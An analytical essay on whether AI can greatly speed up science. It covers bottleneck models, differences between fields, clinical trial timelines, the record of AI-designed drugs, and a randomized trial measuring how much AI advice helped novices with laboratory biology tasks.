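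He also argues from experience. The matrix calculation behind one large statistical analysis would take him a lifetime by hand, he says, and his computer does it in a minute. Economists rely on such calculations all the time, but their understanding of the economy has improved far less. Jones (2026) makes the same point about telescopes and microscopes in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. They improved human sight almost infinitely, but astronomers still struggle with dark matter and doctors with many diseases. He admits that progress in economics is hard to measure, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

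Bottlenecks may weaken in future because θ reflects how well one task can stand in for another. If a trustworthy simulation can replace an experiment, more reasoning makes up for less laboratory work. Jones's examples show that improving one tool rarely transforms a field, but AI might improve many tools at once and replace some of the slow ones.

Jones thinks researchers could find θ for a particular field by varying how well people or machines perform each task and measuring how the result changes. They could measure γ from tests of AI on real research. In PaperBench, for example, AI systems try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, which the test's designers broke into 8,316 graded tasks. The best system scored 21% in 2025. Newer systems may do much better, but the test covers only work done on a computer.

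An average test score can also be misleading. An AI that gets 98% of an exam right has done very well, but Jones points out in his talk that a rocket with 2% of its parts wrong doesn't fly.

Faster progress in one field may run into a second set of limits, which Jones calls "double bottlenecks". People who survive heart disease can still die of cancer or develop dementia, so a long and healthy life requires progress against many diseases. If half of the relevant fields went a hundred times as fast and the other half did not speed up, the harmonic mean of their speeds would only about double.

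### Waiting that money can't shorten

Jones's model allocates a budget, so the slow tasks in it are ones that a laboratory can do more of by spending more. The model leaves out waiting time, such as a battery test that takes a hundred days however much the laboratory spends.

This changes the results in the table. At θ = −1, making half the tasks free quadruples the speed of progress only because the laboratory spends the savings on the other half. If the other half consists of waiting, more money can't speed it up, and the gain from moving the money disappears.

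Suppose researchers on the ten-year project spend two of the six years of physical work waiting for instruments and four letting samples age. More money can buy instruments and remove the queue, but it can't make the samples age faster. With instant thinking and no queue, the project would still take four years, making it 2.5 times as fast.

Spending figures don't show this problem well, because waiting often costs little. A sample sitting on a shelf may use almost none of a project's budget but take up most of its time. A field could therefore look easier to accelerate when we measure its tasks in dollars than when we measure them in years. Clinical trials are an important example, because researchers may have to follow patients for years.

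Running experiments in parallel doesn't solve this either, because completing more of them in the same time doesn't necessarily produce the final result sooner. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that experiments remain a bottleneck even for very capable reasoners, since researchers use the result of one test to decide what to try next. Drug researchers can't test every candidate at once, because a common estimate puts the number of possible drug-like molecules at about 10^33.

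Better methods can shorten some waits. Battery researchers predicted full lifetimes from the first 50 charging cycles, replacing most of the wait with a calculation. Since spending money on finding such methods can save time, Jones's omission matters most where nobody has a reliable early measurement.

### Differences between fields

The same AI could transform one field and barely change another. Jones expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is cognitive. He thinks gains may be modest in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large share of the work. In his talk, he says that AlphaFold will help people discover cancer drugs but won't make discovery ten times faster, because so many later steps need a laboratory. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) similarly predicts that how much each field speeds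 up will depend on how well it can remove delays in checking results.

Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, puts rough numbers on some of these differences. He sorts the things that slow research down into five kinds:

- deep intelligence, such as new theories and creative leaps
- routine work, such as cleaning data and writing simple code
- experiments and data
- infrastructure and capital, such as telescopes and factories
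- verification and regulation, from peer review to aircraft safety certificates

He thinks AI mainly helps with intelligence and routine work, and with parts of experiments and verification. He then applies Amdahl's law to the share of the total that AI can help with.

| Field | Share AI can address | Largest speed-up |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pure mathematics | about 90% | 10 times |
| Commercial aviation | about 30% | 1.4 times |
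| Drugs and materials | no figure | no figure |

These figures are one researcher's judgements, and he offers no measurements to support them. An error in the aviation figure would matter less. If the true share is 40% instead of 30%, the limit rises only from 1.4 to 1.7. In mathematics, a share of 95% instead of 90% would double the limit to 20, and 99% would raise it to 100. The limit is therefore most sensitive to small errors in fields where AI can do nearly all the work.

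Duraisamy calls his own analysis simplistic. The five kinds of bottleneck depend on one another, and he accepts that AI might change their proportions or help create tools that ease the physical ones. But he says that "under no circumstances" will aviation speed up tenfold, because companies have to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours, convince regulators and replace fleets worth hundreds of billions of dollars. That would follow if the share really were stuck near 30%. A tenfold gain would require AI to remove 90% of the delay, so it would have to change how companies build, test and certify aircraft, as well as how they design them.

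### Slow steps that aren't physical

Some of the steps in Duraisamy's aviation example, such as convincing regulators, aren't physical. DeBardeleben also thinks that physical access is only one of several limits. He describes a "scarcity inversion". Today expert time is scarce, and laboratories organise their work around it. If machine reasoning becomes abundant, four other things become scarce by comparison:

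- **Selection:** choosing which questions and proposals deserve further work.
- **Physical access:** getting the experiment or observation that would test them.
- **Validation:** establishing which claims the evidence supports.
- **Institutional choice:** deciding whether to act on those claims, and who answers for the decision.

In his imaginary search for a material that can survive extreme conditions, once the laboratory has measured its two samples, the team still has to check the measurements against calibration records and each sample's history. A project leader may then have to choose between the material that would teach scientists most and the one an urgent programme needs.

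The obvious objection is that AI should make selection easier as well as validation. In reply, DeBardeleben points to measurements nobody has made and argues that authority and public legitimacy have to come from an institution.

This is a good reply for physical access and institutional choice, but it weakens the case for treating selection and validation as separate limits, because a much better reasoner could choose experiments and check analyses much faster. The remaining obstacle would often be a missing measurement or a decision that people had reserved for themselves.

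For now, selection is difficult to automate. DeBardeleben cites a test in which AI systems tried to rank scientific hypotheses. A method based on the model's confidence did better than asking a language model to judge them, but it was still far from reliable. The test also used hypotheses that researchers had already published.

The amount of reasoning done by AI is already growing faster than the number of people who supervise it. DeBardeleben reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' work for every day of human work. It also reported a record number of experiments per active experimenter. He cautions that extra computing power may explain part of the increase and that more experiments don't necessarily mean more progress.

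Limits set by institutions differ from the others because people can ease them without making any experiment faster. For example, a legislature can change an approval rule, or a laboratory can let an AI system run low-risk tests without asking each time. DeBardeleben wants a named person or body to remain responsible for consequential decisions even if AI systems take most of the steps. This need not cause much delay if people review only those decisions, but he concedes that reviewing every step would erase much of the advantage of fast agents.

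Thinking might also remain the slow step. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to Amodei's forecast for biology, which amounts to a roughly tenfold speed-up. It assumes that 90% of scientific work is routine and the other 10% consists of insights that must come one after another. If AI made the routine part instant, research would be ten times as fast. That routine part includes running assays and screening compounds, the laboratory work that DeBardeleben expects to be scarce.

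The paper assumes the 90% rather than measuring it, so the match with Amodei's number is not evidence for either of them. It also assumes that AI won't speed up the insights, which is hard to accept for AI as capable as Amodei describes. Part of the argument still holds if each insight has to wait for the result of an experiment prompted by the last one. More thinkers won't help much in that case, but the delay comes from the experiments rather than the insights.

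### Could AI slow science down?

Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one step can't make the whole project slower. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think AI could still slow science as a whole. They argue this in *Could AI slow science?*, a July 2025 essay on their site AI as Normal Technology.

Kapoor and Narayanan begin with what they call the production-progress paradox. The number of scientific papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but the available measures suggest that progress has stayed level or slowed. For example, researchers who compared Nobel-winning discoveries from different decades rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, despite huge growth in funding and staff. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that all these measures have flaws. One, which uses citations to identify disruptive work, doesn't count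 AlphaFold as disruptive.

In "Could AI Slow Science?", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare using AI to produce more papers with adding lanes to a motorway when a toll booth is causing the queue. Scientists can read only so much, and when too many papers appear, they tend to fall back on well-known work. Universities reward scientists for publishing, and AI makes it easier for them to publish more.

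A made-up example shows how this could reduce progress. Suppose a field's reviewers can read 100 papers a week, and authors submit 100, of which ten are important. The reviewers find all ten. AI then raises submissions to 300 and the number of important papers to 15. If the reviewers still read 100 and can't tell in advance which are important, they will find about five, half as many as before, even though the field has produced more. Amdahl's law leaves out this effect because it treats the slow step's time as fixed, however much work arrives.

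Errors make the problem worse. Kapoor and Narayanan report that even before chatbots became common, mistakes in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. They also worry that accurate predictions will lead scientists to keep bad theories. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe could predict the planets' positions very well by adding small corrections, and improving those predictions would not by itself have led them to put the Sun there instead.

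Kapoor and Narayanan fear that AI could drive researchers out of a field by solving its problems without leaving behind people who understand the solutions. They give the example of the mathematician William Thurston. As a graduate student, he solved so many of the main problems about foliations, a topic in geometry, that other mathematicians began to leave the field. Plenty of interesting questions remained, but his papers were hard to follow and he had already proved the most prestigious results.

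The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system* also blames institutions, and argues that faster tools won't solve their problems. For example, it says someone can perform brain surgery a decade before the scientific system considers them ready to run their own research programme. The article says AI has already advanced fields from protein biology to nuclear fusion, but notes that these advances came from systems built for specific scientific problems.

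Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is persuasive if AI only makes papers easier to write. It is weaker as a forecast about much more capable AI, which could also read, sort and check papers. In the made-up example, an AI filter that picked out 100 papers, including 12 of the important ones, would leave the field better off than before. Kapoor and Narayanan want developers to build tools that find errors, and mathematicians already have some that work. In experimental fields, an AI checker can find a wrong calculation or a suspicious graph, but if the samples were contaminated and the paper gives no sign of it, somebody may have to repeat the experiment to discover the problem.

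## Experiments on living things and clinical trials

Medicine is probably the hardest test of Amodei's view that intelligence will get around physical limits. Chemists can now design a molecule in weeks, but nobody can calculate what it will do in a human body over several years, so researchers have to give it to people and wait for the results.

### The path from an idea to an approved drug

Drug developers begin by choosing a target, usually a protein that they think drives a disease. Chemists make and test molecules that act on the target, and the best ones go through safety tests in animals. Three phases of human trials follow, and then a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reviews the results.

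The times and pass rates below for the human phases are mostly FDA figures, as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The range for the early work comes from *AI in Drug Discovery*.

| Step | Typical time | Share that moves on | What takes the time |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Discovery and animal tests | 3 to 6 years | no figure | Thinking, and rounds of making and testing molecules |
| Phase 1: safety and dose, in 20 to 100 people | Several months | 70% | Biology: raising the dose and watching for side effects |
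| Phase 2: first signs of benefit, in up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | 33% | Recruiting patients, then biology |
| Phase 3: proof of benefit, in 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% or 58% | Recruiting patients, then waiting for outcomes |
| FDA review | 6 to 10 months | no figure | Regulation |

The lower Phase 3 figure comes from the FDA, and the higher one from *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* by Teslo, who co-founded a project to make trials cheaper and faster. Of the drugs that enter trials, 6% to 7% would get through all three phases using the FDA's figure, and about 13% using Teslo's. Teslo's figure fits better with the usual estimate that about one in ten succeeds.

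According to CNA's *Big Pharma, with eye on Anthropic*, the pharmaceutical industry's lobby group says the whole process of developing a drug takes 10 to 15 years. The FDA's figures for the three phases of human trials add up to less than seven years, even using the longest estimate for each. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of 10.8 years for the same phases in cancer. Much of the difference is probably time spent on planning, fundraising and recruiting. AI could help with all three, even though the biology would stay the same.

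Drug development has not sped up across the industry so far. IQVIA (2026), a company that runs and analyses clinical trials, found that development times had lengthened again, matching the longest of the past decade. Most drugs now finishing trials entered them before today's AI existed, so this is weak evidence about how AI will affect development times.

### Amodei's forecast and his reasons for it

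Amodei expects biology to progress at least ten times as fast with powerful AI. He argues that a small number of tools and techniques drive more than half of all progress in biology, and that scientists discover roughly one of these a year. His examples include gene editing, better microscopes, cheap DNA sequencing and mRNA vaccines. He thinks that if AI found such tools ten times as often, most other advances in biology and medicine would follow.

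The history of drug research is a problem for this last step. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) lists some of the ways research tools have improved. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s, and the number of molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. But the inflation-adjusted cost of developing each new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010. It might have risen even more without the new tools, and some of Amodei's examples, such as mRNA vaccines, are themselves treatments. Still, better tools clearly don't automatically lead to more medicines.

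Amodei also points out that the same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. But success brings researchers better laboratories and students, and nobody counts the equally able people whose projects failed. Amodei replies in part that many of the successful projects were small and poorly funded, which makes money a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out luck.

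His best argument is that scientists could have made many discoveries years earlier. He says that biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. The history is less clear-cut, because the team that first described CRISPR in 1987 saw only an odd repeated pattern in a bacterium's DNA. In 2005 researchers noticed that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, and in 2007 an experiment confirmed that these stretches protect bacteria from infection. In 2012 researchers showed that they could use CRISPR to cut DNA at a place they chose.

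The 2005 discovery came from comparing recorded sequences, so a better reasoner might have made it as soon as enough sequences existed. It could also have proposed the later experiments sooner. But in 1987 nobody had yet sequenced most of the viral DNA needed for the comparison. AI might have saved a good part of the 25 years, but certainly not all.

Finally, Amodei thinks many discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them in parallel. This is plausible for laboratory tools, but treatments are harder to develop in parallel because their trials compete for patients. A hundred trials with 10,000 patients each would need a million volunteers.

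Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time.

Some readers of Amodei's essay think even this is too cautious. They object that he mostly describes AI a little smarter than the best scientists, when it might become far more capable. Amodei writes in a footnote that AI will probably help build better AI, but that factors other than intelligence will limit the effect. The critics question whether anyone can be sure of that, since AI could put more thought into getting around each obstacle than humanity has ever put into a single problem. They suggest molecule-sized machines, or robots that run experiments much faster, as possible ways around the obstacles.

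This is a fair objection to calling a limit permanent. But a forecast for the next five to ten years depends on how long it would take to get around the limit, which the objection doesn't show.

### Whether better drugs make trials faster

Amodei's forecast allows for a few attempts at each treatment, each taking about a year from start to finish. At that speed, researchers could make ten attempts in a row in a decade, using what they learned from each in the next, but they could complete only one if each attempt took eight years.

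He argues that trials could be fast, since they are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge trial to tell whether it is worth taking. A drug that works very well should need a much smaller one.

The arithmetic partly supports him. Suppose 2% of untreated patients with weak bones have a fracture each year. A trial would need nearly 5,000 people for three years to have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that prevents 30% of fractures. If a drug prevented every fracture, a one-year trial of 1,000 people could show that it works, because there would be about ten fractures among the 500 untreated patients and none among the 500 treated patients.

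Safety testing doesn't get easier in the same way. If a drug seriously harms one patient in a thousand, about 3,000 people must take it for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If the harm takes three years to appear, the trial has to last at least that long.

Teslo objects that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Even if a drug's designers are certain it works, patients still have to enrol, take it and develop whatever side effects it causes. She is right that confidence alone saves no time, though the fracture example shows that a much stronger effect can. Regulators sometimes let researchers stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming, but Teslo doesn't consider this a general solution.

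Trials also teach researchers about the disease. According to Teslo, most AI systems for drug development learn mainly from data on cells and animals, which are imperfect guides to people. Better predictions will need more data from small early trials, so researchers will have to run many more trials before AI can make them a formality.

### What the COVID-19 vaccines could and couldn't skip

The COVID-19 vaccines are the best real example of developing a medicine quickly. This is the timeline for the vaccine Moderna made with the US National Institutes of Health.

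| Date in 2020 | Event | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---:|
| 11 January | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence | 0 |
| 13 January | The team settles the vaccine's design | 2 |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives a dose | 65 |
| 27 July | Phase 3 begins | 198 |
| 16 November | Moderna announces the first Phase 3 result | 310 |
| 18 December | The FDA authorises emergency use | 342 |

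Instant design would have saved two days out of 342. The design was that quick only because of years of earlier laboratory work, including research on a related virus that had shown how to hold the key protein in the right shape.

Most of the time saved came from overlapping steps that companies normally take one after another. Moderna began Phase 2 while it was still following the Phase 1 volunteers, and Phase 3 before Phase 2 had finished. It manufactured doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, because the US government had agreed to bear much of the financial risk. The FDA reviewed the final application in 18 days instead of many months. These changes required money and officials who were willing to act quickly, not better reasoning about biology.

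Other steps could not overlap. Volunteers needed two doses 28 days apart, and the FDA wanted at least half of them followed for two months after the second, which together takes about three months. The trial also needed 30,000 volunteers, and enough of them had to catch COVID-19. By the final analysis 196 had caught it, 185 of them in the placebo group. Cases accumulated quickly because the virus was spreading fast. The same trial for a rare infection would have taken far longer.

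Amodei says the mRNA vaccines took nine months to approve and arguably should have taken about two. Nine months is roughly the time from Moderna's first volunteer to its emergency authorisation; full approval came later. Moderna's trial could not have finished in two months, because the doses and the follow-up took longer. To authorise the vaccine that quickly, the FDA would have had to judge it by the antibodies it produced, or by deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers. With thousands of people dying every day, that might have been the right choice, but it would have meant accepting less evidence about safety.

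### How AI-designed drugs are doing

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a daily pill for psoriasis. Takeda, which owns the drug, expects the FDA to decide in the first quarter of 2027.

Takeda's AI-designed pill clearly works against psoriasis. In two Phase 3 trials, 61% and 52% of patients taking it had at least a 90% improvement after 16 weeks, compared with 5% and 4% on placebo (Fierce Biotech, *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data*, 2026). In a later trial, it cleared the skin completely in more than 2.5 times as many patients as Sotyktu, a rival pill (BioSpace, *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*).

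It is less clear how much credit AI deserves. Nimbus, the company that discovered the drug, used physics-based simulation as well as machine learning. An existing drug, Sotyktu, already acts on the same protein, so the biology was not a new discovery. The drug also faces the usual wait for approval. Takeda announced in December 2025 that the two trials had succeeded, but the FDA's decision is not due until more than a year after that.

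Rentosertib, from the company Insilico Medicine, is a better test because AI helped to find the target as well as the molecule. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that in an early Phase 2 trial with 71 patients at 21 sites in China, patients tolerated it well and the benefit grew with the dose. Only a larger trial can show whether the benefit is real and lasts.

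Other candidates have failed. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* describes DSP-1181, which AI helped design in about a year. Its developers dropped it after Phase 1, even though it appeared safe. Recursion reported that its drug REC-994 had limited benefit, and Exscientia stopped a cancer programme after a competitor's results suggested that the approach would not work well.

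The most widely cited success rates come from Jayatunga and colleagues, who looked at drugs from more than 100 companies built around AI. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that, by their count, 21 of 24 drugs succeeded in Phase 1 and four of ten in Phase 2.

The Phase 1 result is unlikely to be pure luck. If each drug had the FDA's typical 70% chance of success, 21 or more of the 24 would succeed only about 4% of the time. But the companies may have chosen easier problems. Bender and colleagues, cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, note that most of these drugs act on familiar biology, where safety problems are less likely. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* also points out that many of the results came from the companies themselves. IQVIA's more recent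 Phase 1 success rate for AI-enabled drugs at small companies is 75%, much closer to the FDA's typical 70%.

We can learn very little from the Phase 2 result. The usual success rate is 29%, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. If ten ordinary drugs each had that chance, at least four would succeed about a third of the time. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reported a rate of 45% for AI companies, also from limited data.

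There is good reason to expect AI to help more in Phase 1 than in Phase 2. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that Phase 1 mainly tests the molecule, including how the body absorbs it and whether it is safe. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients. AI seems to be better at designing molecules than at choosing targets, though the samples are too small to be sure.

AI's effect on early research is easier to see. The drug company Novo Nordisk told CNA that AI had cut the rounds of designing, making and testing a molecule from about eight to three, and each round from eight weeks to four. That shortens the work from about 64 weeks to 12, but saves only a year of the 10 to 15 it takes to develop a drug. Novartis says getting from the start of a project to a drug candidate now takes 18 months to two years, down from three years.

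Sanofi's claim is more interesting because it involves human trials. The company says an AI-enabled approach let it skip a dose-selection study for its asthma drug lunsekimig, saving at least a year. Amodei predicts this kind of gain, where reasoning makes an experiment unnecessary. All these figures come from the companies, and nobody has checked them independently.

Faster design has not yet led to a large increase in the number of drugs entering trials. In March 2026 researchers counted 129 AI-enabled candidates, up from about 117 eight months earlier. Waqas Haque, a cancer doctor on the team, expects a sharp rise within three years, but doubts that regulators will approve the drugs any sooner. A lack of money doesn't seem to be holding back the best-known companies. Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's AI drug company, has raised at least $7.7 billion without starting a human trial, according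 to BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight*.

### Why better early tests may matter more than more candidates

Most drugs that do well in cells and animals later fail in people. Scannell and Bosley think these early tests explain much of the rise in the cost of new drugs. They define a test's predictive validity as how closely its ranking of candidates matches their ranking in people, and measure it as a correlation, where 0 means the test is useless and 1 means it is perfect.

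Suppose one drug candidate in a hundred would work in people, and a laboratory tests many candidates but sends only the top scorers into trials. The table shows the share of those top scorers that would work, under Scannell and Bosley's statistical model.

| Correlation between test and patients | Choosing the best 1 in 1,000 | Choosing the best 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 5% | 6% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% |
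| 0.5 | 23% | 35% |

When a test predicts clinical outcomes poorly, screening ten times as many candidates barely helps. Raising the test's correlation with those outcomes from 0.4 to 0.5 helps slightly more than a tenfold increase in screening. Scannell and Bosley found this pattern across much of the range they examined, although they suspect most people in drug research would consider a change of 0.1 too small to notice.

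One hypothesis is that good tests tend to fall out of use because they succeed. A test that predicts human results well leads to good treatments, and researchers then move on to diseases that have only poor tests. The resulting decline in test quality could cancel out huge gains in speed. This remains a hypothesis because companies rarely know how well their tests predict human results.

If this is right, AI that only designs more molecules will disappoint. In Decoding Bio's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell argues that AI fed with data from poor biological models produces more wrong answers per second. Novo Nordisk's faster rounds would have the same problem if the test at the end of each round poorly predicted how patients respond. AI would help much more if it improved the tests themselves. Amodei hopes it will, through better cell and animal models or even simulations.

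Osteoporosis, which weakens the bones, shows that a good early test may not be enough. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and tests on these rats predict well which drugs will work. Teslo reports that 83.7% of Phase 3 trials for osteoporosis succeed, but only two drugs are now in late-stage development. The trials put companies off because they typically need 10,000 to 16,000 patients for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion.

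### What faster measures and trial reform could save

Osteoporosis trials take a long time because researchers wait for patients to break bones. They could instead measure bone density, which changes sooner. Bone density is a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Predicting a battery's lifetime from its first 50 cycles is a similar approach.

Shorter trials could also attract more investment in research. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that the FDA accepted surrogate endpoints in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumours, and that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money. The study estimated that getting a treatment to market a year sooner would raise investment by 7% to 23%. Research on diseases of ageing stands to gain the most, because a trial that waits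 for people to die of old age could last decades.

A surrogate can also mislead. In a trial published in 1990, fluoride greatly increased the density of patients' spines without reducing spinal fractures, and patients had more fractures elsewhere. Researchers can trust a surrogate only after comparing it with real outcomes across many trials and types of drug. AI could help with that comparison, and many of the trials already exist. But researchers spent 12 years trying to get bone density accepted as an endpoint, even though years of physical work had already produced the evidence. Teslo says the main obstacles to using it were data scattered among companies, too little funding and a slow, unclear approval process.

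Regulators sometimes have good reason to insist on the slower measure. In November 2026 the FDA refused to approve the lung cancer drug ivonescimab because its Phase 3 trial had not shown that patients lived longer.

Reform could also help trials start sooner. In the United States, a company must usually apply to the FDA before a Phase 1 trial, and an ethics board also reviews the plan. In Australia, most early trials need only an ethics committee's approval and a notice to the regulator, which can still inspect or stop them. People in the industry told Teslo that it takes about half as long there for a trial to start giving patients drugs. Rules like Australia's would bring forward the small trials that could give AI systems data on how drugs behave in people, but they wouldn't shorten a five-year wait for fractures.

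## AI that advises and directs people

The quickest way for an AI system to affect the physical world is to tell people what to do, since this requires no new machines. Sceptics reply that people have had easy access to instructions for decades, and that instructions are often not enough.

### The comparison with the internet

Anyone with a phone can now look up in seconds what once took a trip to a university library. If a lack of knowledge had been limiting production, productivity should have risen sharply and kept rising. In the United States, output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, by close to 3% a year until the mid-2000s, and then by about 1.5% a year again until the pandemic. Google launched in 1998 and Wikipedia in 2001, so growth slowed just as looking things up became easy.

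On this view, AI is one more source of information and will have a similarly modest effect. The comparison has some merit, but growth might have slowed even more without the internet, and official statistics miss much of the value of free services. Internet users also still had to do the hardest part themselves, which was to find the right page, understand it and work out what it meant for their problem. AI can do much of that for them.

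The other half of the sceptics' argument applies to AI as much as to search engines. Some of what skilled people know isn't written down, so neither a search engine nor a language model can look it up.

### What written instructions leave out

The classic study of this problem is the sociologist Harry Collins's work on the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure and is powered by a high-voltage discharge. A Canadian defence laboratory developed it in the late 1960s and kept it secret until 1970. Several British laboratories then tried to build their own, and Collins interviewed the scientists to find out how they learned to do it.

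None of the laboratories got a laser working from published papers or other written sources alone. Those that succeeded had all been in contact with someone who had already built one. Talking to an intermediary who understood the laser but had never made one work did not help. Some laboratories failed even with good contacts.

Collins called the missing knowledge tacit, meaning that people know how to do something but have not put it into words, or can't. For example, one of the electrical leads in the TEA laser had to be short. Some scientists copied the layout of a working laser without realising that the lead's length mattered, so they could not have told anyone else to keep it short.

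Reasoning could uncover tacit knowledge of this kind. Once somebody notices that the lead matters, the advice fits into one sentence, and a good enough reasoner might work it out from the physics of the circuit or by comparing photographs of working and non-working lasers. Scientists also withheld some details from their rivals that they could easily have written down.

Manual skill is harder to pass on. Grace Chahyadinata, a graduate student at Harvard, has implanted tiny lenses in the brains of hundreds of mice. She says in Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can’t Do Science* (2026) that "a lot of these things aren't teachable". Surgeons use a landmark on the skull to locate their target, but the landmark differs from mouse to mouse, and she struggled to explain to an undergraduate how she knows where to aim.

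AI may be good at putting some tacit knowledge into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) used language models to write down what expert tutors know about responding to a student's mistake, then gave this guidance to novice tutors. But the tutors worked entirely in text, so the experiment provides little evidence about manual skills.

### A trial with 153 novices

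*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of AI advice in a physical laboratory. The researchers wanted to know whether AI could help untrained people acquire biological skills with dangerous uses, but the results also matter for ordinary research.

The team recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to complete molecular biology tasks. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI blocked. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

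| Outcome | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Completed the core sequence of three tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task, one of the three | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Forecasters' median prediction for the core sequence | 27% | 12% |

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known. Virologists were the least accurate, with median predictions of 40% for the AI group and 30% for the other. People with good forecasting records did better, but they too expected AI to help far more than it did.

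So few people finished the core sequence that the trial can't rule out a large effect on it. The team calculated that a trial with this many completions had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To get more from the data, the team pooled all the tasks in a statistical model after seeing the results. The model estimates that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (about a quarter fewer successes) to 2.62 (more than twice as many). It puts the probability that AI helps at all at about 86%.

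Other results also suggest a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 stages the team tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached that stage, and its members successfully grew cells about six days sooner. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, calls this "a positive trend".

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it grew more confident that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, above any single AI model. This fits Collins's account, because a video can show how to hold or judge something that a written answer can only describe.

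Poor planning was a problem as well as missing hand skills. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the AI group's chat transcripts and notebooks for one task that began with a planning step on a computer. The original analysis suggested that 56 people had got this step right, but the re-examination found that only 29 had started their last attempt with a plan that could work, and that the AI models had often given wrong advice. Of those 29 people, 12 (41%) succeeded.

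If all 60 people who reached this stage had started with a workable plan and then succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who planned badly may also have been worse at lab work, but it suggests better advice alone could have made a real difference. Rodriguez and his co-authors report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

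The gap between advice and results is much smaller when the whole task is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to more than 17%. But it made no clear difference in one test of long written answers.

An earlier pilot study at Los Alamos, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), had more encouraging results, but it tested only ten beginners. Each attempted a three-day task in a physical laboratory. Three of the five with AI completed it on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would still occur about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck.

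As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the larger trial with newer models. Four leading models came out while the trial was running, according to a member of the trial team in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. Forecasters who had seen the 2025 result expected little change, with a median prediction for the AI group of 7% if somebody repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They had been far too optimistic about the first trial and may now have overcorrected.

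### The AI as principal investigator

The trial does not test the arrangement Amodei has in mind. His "virtual biologist" would produce new data by telling people which experiments to run, as a principal investigator (the head of a research group) does with graduate students. He says many biologists instead expect AI to analyse their data better but not to produce more or better data.

A principal investigator may not have touched a pipette for years, because students do the lab work. In the trial, the person who knew least was in charge, and had to decide what to ask but often couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one. Under Amodei's arrangement, the AI would be in charge and trained people would do the manual work. The AI would need to tell them which sample to make and what to do next, but not how to handle a sample.

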